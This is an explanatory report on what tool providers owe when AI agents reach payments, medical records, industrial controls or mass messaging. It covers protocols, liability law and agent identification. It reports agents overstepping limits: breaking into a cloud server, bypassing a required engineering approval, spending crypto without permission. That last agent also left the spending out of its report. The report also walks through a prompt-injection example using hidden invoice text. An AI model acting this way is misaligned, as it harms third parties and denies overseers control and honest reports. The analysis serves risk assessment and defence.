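# What Tool Providers Owe When They Give AI Agents Access to Credentials, Money, Medical Records, Industrial Controls or Mass Messaging

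## What a tool provider is and what an AI agent does with access

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is any service through which the agent can look something up or change something outside itself, such as a payment interface, a hospital's records system, a bulk email service or a controller on a factory network. The company that supplies the service is the tool provider. Many tool providers built their systems long before agents existed, for people at keyboards or for conventional software that does the same thing every time. An agent chooses its own steps, and may choose different ones when given the same task again.

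An AI agent has an operator, the company or person that sets it up and runs it, and a user, the person it acts for. Old law covers some of what a tool provider owes the operator, the user and people outside the arrangement when it gives the agent access, but the rest is unsettled.

Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta released Muse, an assistant that browses the web, sends email and books travel. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200, and in the first week Meta had to get the payment processor Stripe to raise credit limits. Setup figures can overstate regular use, though. Internal data reported in The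 Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, launched in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company opened it to the $20 tier and to Europe on 2 December, but gives no user count. Dots can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The shop in this example is a tool provider, though its staff may not think of it as one.

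### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this morning. The operator's software passes that sentence to the model with a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the details a call must supply. The model responds with text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. The operator's software then makes the call, because the model cannot open a mailbox or send money itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a request with the tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. To pay the plumber, the model first requests a search of the mailbox. The invoice comes back as text, and the model extracts the amount and the account number. It then produces a new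 call, which the software sends to the payment provider, to pay £180 into that account.

The call includes a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or a token (a credential for software, which the provider can limit and later revoke). Providers can receive such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs, apply access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. So the payment provider checks that the token is genuine, that it allows payments and not only balance checks, that the amount and account number make sense, and that the agent has not sent a hundred such calls in the past minute. If the call passes every check, the provider makes the payment. The server then returns a confirmation, the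 operator's software adds it to the conversation, and the model writes a message telling the user that the bill is paid.

The server can also refuse, or pause the call until it gets further input. When MCP servers refuse a call, they return errors that explain the problem, such as that a departure date must be in the future, so that the model can correct the details and try again. A provider that rejects a £5,000 payment as over the limit may therefore receive a request for £4,999 a moment later.

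The provider sees very little of this. It gets the tool's name, the details of the call, the credential and some data identifying the calling software. The user's sentence, the invoice and the model's plan stay with the operator. MCP has no sessions, so a ten-step plan arrives as ten separate requests. A server that needs to connect them has to issue an identifier and should check the caller's right to use it every time. The standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the confirmation prompt appears in the operator's application, so a payment provider cannot know whether anybody clicked "yes" unless it asks the user itself.

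### The parties in the chain

In spring 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to consider who should be held responsible for harm caused by AI agents. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the discussion paper IMDA published that May, sorts the parties into seven categories. They apply to the plumber's invoice as follows.

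| IMDA's category | Role | In the case of the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provides the model that plans and selects tools | The AI company whose model reads the invoice |
| Tooling provider | Provides the tools that agents call | The mail service and the payment provider |
| Platform provider | Provides a platform on which others build agents | The agent-building service, if there is one |
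| System provider | Builds the agent | The firm that sells the assistant |
| Deployer | Uses agents for its own business | Nobody, unless the payer is, say, a letting agency |
| End user | Uses the agent, at work or at home | The person who owes the money |
| Third party | Feels the effects | The plumber |

The operator may be a system provider or a deployer, depending on who runs the agent, and one company can have several of these roles. For example, OpenAI develops the model behind Dots, builds the product and runs it.

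IMDA lists what each party controls, which the working group took as a starting point for judging whether that party had taken reasonable care. A tooling provider controls the tool's code, functions and security, as well as its interface, access controls and rate limits. It does not control when the agent calls the tool or the context in which the end user uses it. However, a provider can extend its control through the tool's design. If it offers "pay an existing payee" instead of "pay anyone", it still does not know why the agent is calling, but it prevents many misuses.

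IMDA's worked case shows that the categories can be hard to apply. Alice asks her assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document on the servers of a cloud company, Z, which are down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the servers to get the details and exposes other customers' files. Here the "tooling provider" is the firm whose software clicks and types in a browser for the agent, and that software worked correctly. Z counts only as a third party, although agents were using its systems. The group left open whether a company in Z's position should guard against agents specifically, and suggested that the answer may depend on whether it knew of their visits or wanted them. For this report's purposes, both companies are tool providers because an agent acts through both, even though Z never agreed to be one.

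### Three ways in

A provider has the most control when it builds an interface for agents. It then decides which actions are available, and under MCP it can show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. Meta is developing a standard of this kind, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". However, outsiders can wrap an MCP server around a provider's existing interface, so agents may reach the provider through tools it didn't design.

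Alternatively, the user can give the agent delegated access by approving a connection to an account, which lets the agent in without holding the user's password. Banks already grant such access to budgeting apps like Quicken, and most have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. The connection often runs through an intermediary. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Muse makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, and Zuckerberg said Plaid had never seen such activity with its connector on any other service.

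A customer can also give an agent their password, and the provider may never learn of it. The agent can then do whatever the customer can do. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that in October major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts. The agents had the customers' permission and login details, but their access broke most banks' rules. One executive described struggling to tell agents apart, or to tell authorised agents from those that had gone rogue. The report relies on unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley denied having observed rogue agents on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. The White House adviser David Sacks objected that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were "in no way cyberattacks". He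 has a point, but a customer's permission does not mean that the bank has agreed to the access.

Sharing logins with agents is now a product feature. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. The user approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model never sees the password when 1Password is used, but this doesn't limit what a signed-in dot can do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists the remaining checks as rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. These checks are part of OpenAI's system, not the website's. A site with no arrangements for agents has to rely on its existing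 defences. For example, merchants' fraud filters may block purchases through OpenAI's payment feature even after the user has passed a security check, as Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out.

### What a wrong action costs

An agent with access to credentials can reach everything they open. If it leaks a password or issues a token with overly broad permissions, the damage may not be visible at the time. It comes later and elsewhere, often to another provider. Revoking the credential takes seconds once somebody notices, but an intruder keeps any data already copied.

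How easily a payment can be reversed depends largely on the method. A shop may give a refund and a cardholder can dispute a charge, but an instant transfer or a cryptocurrency payment often can't be recovered once the recipient has moved it on. Small mistakes cost money too. Vogel (2026) recounts in *EqualAI CEO* that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee.

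An agent that can read medical records may disclose private information, which nobody can undo. If it can also write to the records, it may introduce errors, such as leaving out an allergy. Staff can correct these if they find them before a clinician relies on the record to prescribe.

When an agent has access to industrial controls, a software error can cause physical damage or injury. The computers that monitor and run pumps, turbines and production lines are called operational technology. An engineer can reset a wrong value on one in a moment, but that won't repair a burst main or heal an injured worker. Cutting the agent off halfway through an operation can also be dangerous, which is not true of a shopping assistant.

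In mass messaging, the harm grows with the number of recipients. A mistaken text to one person is a nuisance, but a false evacuation notice sent to a million phones could start a panic, and a correction will not reach everyone who read the original. The people harmed have usually had no dealings with the agent or its user.

### Error, hijacking and misuse

An agent errs when it does something its user did not want and nobody has interfered with it. Examples include Yeh's dinner booking and the email that Instinct sent for another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, without consulting her. Error in this sense also covers conduct that would look deliberate in a person. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and then left the spending out of its report. Alice's agent also erred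 in this sense.

An agent is hijacked when an outsider controls what it does. One technique, prompt injection, is peculiar to agents. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because, in the loop described above, the operator's software feeds tool output back to the model alongside the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the user's authority. Suppose the plumber's invoice contains a line in white type on a white background, saying that £1,800 is now due to a new account number. If the model acts on it, the payment provider receives a well-formed call with a valid token. Providers can also pass such text along themselves, because strangers can write in payment references, product reviews and free-text notes, which a server then returns on request.

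In June, OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to curb data theft by this route (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*). In December, according to Xcelcor, the company still said that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. Ordinary software flaws can also let an attacker in. In September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, showed that if a Mac was already infected with malware, the malware could use a flaw in the Muse app to gain control of the assistant. Meta quickly fixed the flaw.

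Misuse is when a properly working agent does something wrong because its user wants it to, such as trying out stolen passwords or sending a scam to a hundred thousand phone numbers.

An agent's error, a hijacking and deliberate misuse by the user can look identical to the provider. A request to send £1,800 to a new account might come from a misread figure, a planted instruction or a user who is laundering money. Asking the user to confirm will catch many errors and some hijackings, but a dishonest user will confirm the request. Checking the user's identity deters some misuse but doesn't prevent errors such as a misread invoice. Providers and operators have so far been poor at noticing any of these problems. Of 59 incidents since July 2025 in a public record by the security firm Manifold, which Vogel cites, security controls detected 11, and the median incident took 70 days to come to light.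 The record includes only incidents that came to light, so the true detection rate is probably lower.

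## Working out what the law already holds a tool provider responsible for

A tool provider owes the most to its own customers, under contract. Its liability to everyone else depends mainly on whether it took reasonable care, and it is far from clear what that means when an AI agent calls the tool. The EU is about to add liability without fault for some defective software, though not for lost money or leaked records.

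Most of the lawyers IMDA convened thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving agents, but expected claimants to struggle with proof and cost. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) takes an economic approach and also concludes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. These general rules apply alongside the special rules for banking, health and industrial control.

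### What a contract can settle

Before it issues a token, a provider that publishes an interface for agents can set terms covering which actions an agent may take, who bears the loss when an agent with a valid token makes a mistake, the most the provider will pay, and when it may cut off access. Some banks' terms already put losses on customers who share their passwords, and health privacy law dictates parts of some contracts. The provider can also require the operator to reimburse it for claims by outsiders, though it can recover only as much as the operator is able to pay.

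Contract terms matter when someone wants to undo what software has done, as in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which trading programs dealt with one another. It failed to update some security credentials and so lost access to outside prices, and B2C2's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party from a contract if the other knew of its mistake. The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer had known of the mistake when writing the program. The programmer had not, so the contracts stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen a gross error.

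The programs in Quoine were deterministic, as IMDA points out. A programmer's state of mind is a poor guide to the actions of an agent that chooses its own steps, and a company that controls an agent could use the majority's test to disown whatever it had not expected. The dissenting judge's test would undo more absurd deals but make it harder for traders to know when a deal was final. A provider can avoid much of this argument by including a right to reverse transactions in its terms. In IMDA's example, a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

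Under a doctrine called privity, such terms generally bind only the people who agree to them, and outsiders generally can't enforce them. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the provider has a contract with the customer but usually none with the agent's operator. In IMDA's hypothetical case, Alice's assistant came from a company, Y, whose terms made users responsible for everything the agent did. Those terms might protect Y against claims by Alice, but they don't bind the cloud company Z or the customers whose files the agent exposed. Similarly, a messaging service's terms with a sender don't bind the people who receive the messages.

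Some contract terms are unenforceable even between the parties. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, for example, stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and lets it exclude liability for other losses from negligence only as far as is reasonable. Members of IMDA's group worried that, without such limits, every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving all of it with the end user, who has the least power to negotiate.

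### When the EU AI Act will require a contract

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, will require some tool providers to sign a written agreement with the company that markets a high-risk AI system. The requirement covers any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes used in that high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. If an agent screens job applicants, for instance, a background-check service might have to document what its interface returns and how often the results are wrong. The article does not settle who pays if somebody is harmed.

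Many tool providers will fall outside the article. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary shopping assistant would not normally count. The scope of the word "used" is also unclear, because an agent may call public interfaces that its developer never selected. The article exempts tools, services, processes and components that a third party makes public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. A volunteer who publishes a free MCP server would therefore not need an agreement, but a company selling access to the service behind it might.

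Article 25(4) will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The July amendments also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the new penalty clause refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention companies that only supply tools, so regulators may be able to fine the tool provider's customer but not the tool provider.

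### Negligence, step by step

Someone who has no contract with the provider can still sue it in negligence. They must show that the provider owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused their loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

A payment provider can hardly deny owing a duty of care to the customer whose account it debits. Strangers would find it harder to show that they are owed one. Singapore's courts ask whether the damage was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. IMDA's group generally agreed that harm to Z and its customers was foreseeable, but doubted that the relationship was close enough, because a duty to them would be close to a duty to the whole world. The opposing argument was that companies should have such people in mind when they build products for use at scale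 and everyone expects them to fix security holes. Some members added that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its relationship with the people the agent might harm. Courts in England and much of the US also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which would defeat many strangers' claims over misdirected payments.

Whether the provider fell short depends on what it could have done with the parts it controls. It would clearly fall short if it gave a bookkeeping agent a token that permits payments when the agent only needs to read balances. IMDA's list of possible errors by tool providers includes authorisations that break the rule of least privilege, under which software gets only the permissions its task needs.

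Fault is harder to find when the tool works as designed, as the browser software did in Alice's case. The group asked whether the software's supplier should have added safeguards, and thought the answer might depend on how the break-in happened. The supplier could have blocked the website if the agent had gone through one already known to be harmful, but there may have been nothing unusual to block if the agent typed into an ordinary login page.

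Z had taken industry-standard security measures. If it had not, a court could have found it contributorily negligent and reduced its compensation, and Z might have owed money to the customers whose files leaked. The group thought that what people expect of companies like Z may change as agents become common. Now that millions of people have personal agents, a large bank or shop will struggle to argue that it did not expect to encounter one.

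Many claims could fail on causation. The claimant has to show that the provider's lapse made a difference, although the model's training, the operator's software and the user's instructions may all have contributed to the harm. Someone must first establish which agent acted and for whom. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that this is difficult when agents can copy themselves, split up a task and vanish. A provider can make this easier for both itself and the claimant by giving each agent its own token and recording the agent's calls.

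The agent's written reasoning is weak evidence because it may not reflect what produced the action. Alice had told her agent to ask before doing anything high-impact. According to its reasoning, the agent recognised the break-in as such an action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. If that account is accurate, clearer instructions would not have prevented the break-in. Some members of the group thought courts could manage such problems as they do elsewhere, by dividing fault between the parties. Others thought it was far harder to prove things about AI than about anything courts had dealt with before. Herbosch agrees that courts could manage, and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

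Courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how an AI system works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. By the same reasoning, a court could infer fault without examining the model if a payment provider accepts a token that it revoked last week. The inference is weaker where the operator, the model developer and the tool provider could each have caused the loss.

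### Is an unexpected act a foreseeable harm?

Agents do things nobody predicted, so defendants will argue that the resulting loss was too remote. According to IMDA's paper, a duty of care requires a foreseeable risk of harm, and compensation is limited to foreseeable types of harm. The way the harm comes about generally doesn't have to be foreseeable, so on this view an agent's strange choice of method is no defence. For example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may lose money.

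It is still hard to decide what counts as a type of harm. In Alice's case, a defendant could argue that hacking a cloud company was an abnormal escalation from making bookings, and that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk. They heard about a coding agent that needed approval for a change from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the change anyway. But if it is enough to foresee that "something unforeseen will happen", every possible harm is foreseeable, and the rule on remoteness would not limit liability at all.

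A provider whose tool does one thing will find it harder to argue that it could not foresee the type of harm. A payment interface can foreseeably lose money, a records system can foreseeably disclose private information, and a pump controller can foreseeably injure someone, even if the agent came to make the call in an unusual way. The supplier of a general browser tool can make the argument more credibly.

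California's AB 316, now in force, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A payment company that only receives an agent's calls may not fall into any of those groups, and either way it can still argue that it took reasonable care or did not cause the loss.

### Lending a dangerous tool

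A person who lends a car to a friend they know is drunk can be liable for the crash under the doctrine of negligent entrustment. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law, applies the doctrine to anyone who supplies a movable thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other trait. The supplier is then liable for the physical harm that results.

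The doctrine fits AI agents badly because access to an online service is not a movable thing and an agent is not a person, although a court might treat the operator as the borrower. The doctrine also requires physical harm, which excludes stolen money and disclosed records. The comparison is still attractive, because a token resembles a car key and some agents are plainly unfit to have one. Yao similarly compares the developer of an unconstrained agent to somebody who equips a contractor with dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use.

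A claimant would also need to show that the provider had reason to distrust this particular agent or its operator. Knowing that agents make mistakes isn't enough, because all drivers make mistakes too, and lending a car to an ordinary driver isn't negligent. The claimant's strongest case would be one in which an agent has already sent dangerous values to an industrial pump, the provider knows this and leaves the agent's access in place, and the agent's next command injures a worker.

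Other doctrines put the duty to vet an agent on whoever chose it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss negligent selection and negligent supervision, under which a person who delegates work must choose and monitor their agent with reasonable care. The person delegating is the user or the operator, and the tool provider normally has no part in the choice.

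Yao would sometimes hold the tool provider liable anyway. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao argues that if the available tools allowed such commitments without spending caps, limited authority or a request for confirmation, "the developer, tool provider, or deployer may bear liability". This is a scholar's proposal, and it groups companies in very different positions. A payment service can cap spending, but an email service that carried the agent's messages could have stopped the deal only by reading them and recognising that one accepted a contract.

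### The case for a narrow duty

Tool providers can draw support from Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a US Supreme Court decision that did not involve AI agents. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The group had used their platforms to recruit and raise funds, and the platforms' algorithms had recommended its content. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the Islamic State much like their billion other users and had otherwise been passive. The plaintiffs had also identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illicit purposes. The Court observed that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that phone companies are not normally liable for their customers' crimes.

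A payment or messaging service can make a similar argument. It offers everyone the same functions and usually doesn't know what a call is for. To find out, it would have to question users or read what their agents had read, which would be expensive and would invade the privacy of millions of innocent people. Smaller providers might refuse to serve agents instead.

But Taamneh concerned an anti-terrorism statute that requires a defendant to have knowingly given substantial assistance, and negligence requires no such knowledge. The Court also left open the possibility of liability for a company that provides routine services in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. It cited an earlier case about a drug distributor that sold morphine by mail in quantities far beyond normal medical need. A login service that lets one agent try 50,000 stolen passwords in an afternoon looks more like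 that distributor than like a phone company.

Ignorance can therefore excuse a provider only for what it could not reasonably have known. A payment service may be excused for not knowing why an agent wanted to send £1,800, but not for giving the agent an unlimited token or ignoring a report that somebody had hijacked the agent.

### Defective software under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive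 still covers products marketed earlier.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, but information does not. If a records system corrupts a patient's file, the software may be defective, but a mistake that a doctor typed into the file isn't a product defect.

The directive also excludes services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer controls the connection. The directive's examples include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge and a voice assistant that controls other products. Control includes authorising or consenting to a third party's service, but a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A remote-control service that a pump maker approves for its pumps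 could therefore be a component, but an unofficial connector that a customer found online probably isn't. Courts will have to decide whether something like a payment interface is cloud software or merely a service.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The supplier loses the exemption if it charges a price, or if it takes personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

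Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for some kinds of loss. In each case in the table, a defect in the tool is assumed to have caused the harm.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's payment of £1,800 goes to a fraudster | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A patient's medical history leaks | No | Privacy breaches do not trigger this liability, though data protection law may give a claim |
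| A pump injures a worker | Yes | Personal injury, which includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost | Destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes a factory's production data | No | The data serve professional purposes |

So the directive matters most to suppliers of industrial controls and medical software, and least to payment providers. Even an injured worker must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product and which other products they are likely to connect to it. If agents predictably send commands to a controller, and it accepts a pressure setting that would burst the pipe, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the controller followed the command.

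### Fault or strict liability

IMDA's group used Alice's case to compare fault-based liability with strict liability, which does not require a claimant to prove carelessness. The case is hard for a fault-based system because everyone may have behaved reasonably. Alice had told the agent to check with her, Y had warned that its agent might act unexpectedly, the browser tool worked, and Z's security met industry standards. If no one was at fault, Z and its customers bear their own losses under that system.

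One strict scheme the group considered would make a defined set of companies share liability and let the victim claim from any of them. The companies would then argue among themselves over how much each should contribute. One of them, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim, might have to pay first. The group named the model developer, the system provider and the deployer as examples of possible members of the set, but not the tool provider.

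Supporters of strict liability wanted to spare victims the work of tracing a fault through several opaque systems. They also expected it to encourage companies to build more narrowly defined products with better safeguards. Opponents feared that companies would face unlimited claims for harms that spread unpredictably, and that users would take less care. They also objected that a company that had invested in testing would be no better off than one that hadn't. Others replied that even careful companies had chosen to release something they knew to be unpredictable.

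Members also disagreed over an English precedent, Rylands v Fletcher (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, a landowner is liable without fault when something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was comparable to an escape, but others were reluctant to class agents as dangerous.

The compromises they discussed included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to consumer cases, capping damages, and covering only harm within one or two steps of the company. The last of these might help tool providers less than it seems, because they are often the last company to handle a request before it takes effect and so may be only one step from the harm. Another option was to keep liability based on fault but presume certain facts in the victim's favour, which would give companies a reason to keep good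 records.

US courts will probably continue to require proof of fault. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, as the law stands, judges who think AI benefits society are unlikely to hold its developers liable without proof of carelessness. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security. If courts won't hold the makers of agents strictly liable, they have even less reason to impose strict liability on a payment service that an agent happened to use. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy the models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

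### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Lior's view resembles a long-standing idea in the economics of law, that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian trace the idea to Calabresi and Melamed (1972) and explain that it might favour liability for companies that supply AI agents, because users often cannot tell whether an agent has a defect and could not fix one if they found it. The companies object that they cannot predict how customers will use their agents. Gabison and Xian therefore also see a role for contracts, which let the parties reallocate the risk once the law has made clear who initially bears it.

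A tool provider is the cheapest preventer of some losses but not others. It can cap payments or revoke a token for almost nothing, but would have to spend heavily to discover what the user originally asked for. US courts have a way to compare such costs. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

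B < P × L

Suppose that one in 2,000 agent payments to a new payee goes wrong, and that the average loss is £900. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is £900 ÷ 2,000, or 45p per payment. The provider could text the customer and wait for approval, at a cost of 18p including the customer's time. If this stops 60% of the losses, it saves 27p per payment, which is more than the 18p cost. A provider that doesn't send the text is therefore negligent by Hand's test.

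The provider could instead have an employee phone the customer, which costs £4 and stops 90% of losses. The call would save an average of 40.5p, far less than it costs, so the provider need not make it. But if the payment is £40,000 and the odds are the same, the expected loss is £20. The text would save £12 and the call £18. Replacing the text with a call costs £3.82 more and saves £6 more, so the provider must now call. By the same arithmetic, a provider might have to require human approval for a change to a water pump but not for a £10 purchase.

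A court applying Hand's test examines one party's precaution at a time, whereas the cheapest-preventer argument compares the parties. Under that argument, if the operator could stop the same 60% of losses for 5p because the user already has the operator's app open, the operator should bear the loss. Under Hand's test, a court might still find both companies negligent. The payment provider cannot see whether the operator asked the user anything, so it would be unwise to leave out its own check unless the operator can prove that it asked.

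Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, and the figures are hard to get. Most providers don't know how often agent requests go wrong, and some harms, such as the exposure of a psychiatric history, have no obvious monetary value. The formula still helps a provider make its own decisions, because using it requires the provider to write down its assumptions, which it can revise after each incident.

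### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurers need the same figures. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, regards it as settled that an agent is a tool and that the law attributes its actions to its owner. The price of insuring an agent is still unsettled. Agents leave thin records and may behave differently each time, so insurers have trouble establishing what happened in past incidents and estimating how often they will recur.

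It may also be unclear which insurance policy applies. If an agent leaks its credentials while calling an outside service, Li classes the loss as a cyber risk. If it sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, the loss falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In Li's third example, one agent tells another about its owner's clients, and the loss could fall under both.

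Insurance can compensate victims when the provider can't afford to, and it spreads the cost of rare accidents over many companies. An insurer can also require spending limits or detailed logs before it offers cover. But the provider remains liable and must pay anything above the policy's limit. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and a payment can't make a disclosed medical record private again. Insurers may also worry that a single flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

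A provider should ask its insurer, before admitting agents, whether the policy covers damage done by an agent with a valid token. If the policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer may argue that the provider authorised the agent's access.

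## Deciding which agents to let in and checking who stands behind them

A tool provider can refuse all agents, admit all of them, or admit only those that pass its checks. Some banks and holders of health records have less choice, because the law requires them to share data with software their customers pick. Other providers are mostly free to refuse, although a US appeals court ruling in August 2026 made it harder to enforce a refusal under anti-hacking law. The checks available to providers that admit agents are fairly good for identifying someone to hold responsible, but poor for predicting what an agent will do.

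### Telling an agent from a person

Software that visits a website normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program. An AI agent's operator can use the string to disclose that the visitor is an agent. But anyone can write anything in the string, so an agent that claims to be an ordinary copy of Chrome will look like one.

If an agent doesn't declare itself, the provider has to identify it by its behaviour. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, unreliable and suggest that a provider could give less access to visitors that work faster than people do. This would also restrict some people, such as those whose password manager fills in a form instantly, and an operator can get around it by slowing its agent down. Detection is harder still when the agent works inside the customer's browser,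 because its requests come from the same device as the customer's clicks.

Chan and colleagues also propose a separate entrance for agents, called an agent channel. The provider could close it during an attack without shutting people out, and attackers would have fewer places to plant instructions than on a web page. But agents could bypass the channel. In early 2025, agents struggled with pages designed for people, so operators had a reason to prefer a special interface. Now that Muse and Dots can use ordinary websites, the provider has to offer an advantage over them, such as a higher limit on requests.

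### Which company is calling

A signed web request is much better evidence of who runs an agent than a user-agent string. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. Before the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from chosen parts of the request, such as the destination, the time and the contents. The provider downloads the published key and checks that the signature fits. If the signature covers a payment amount and someone changes it from £180 to £1,800 on the way, the check fails. An expiry time limits how long anyone can reuse a captured request.

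The signature ties the request to a website, but a fraudster can set up a website in minutes. The provider still has to find out which company owns the site, or accept only keys from companies it has already vetted. The signature also doesn't distinguish one of the operator's million users from another.

Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs for this purpose. Each ID would identify one instance, meaning a running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and history. A token can do this within a single service, but an ID could work across services, so a bank and a shop could discover that the same agent had caused trouble at both. An ID could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, and let a provider block one agent without blocking the operator's other customers. However, an attacker who saw the records kept under an ID might learn which sites the agent visits and plant instructions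 there.

Only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, according to figures in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). If ten agents share a key, the provider can't tell which of them sent a payment.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats an agent's program as its identity. The prototype produces a mathematical proof that the approved code ran, so an operator can't get one agent approved and then substitute another. But every software update creates a new identity for the provider to approve.

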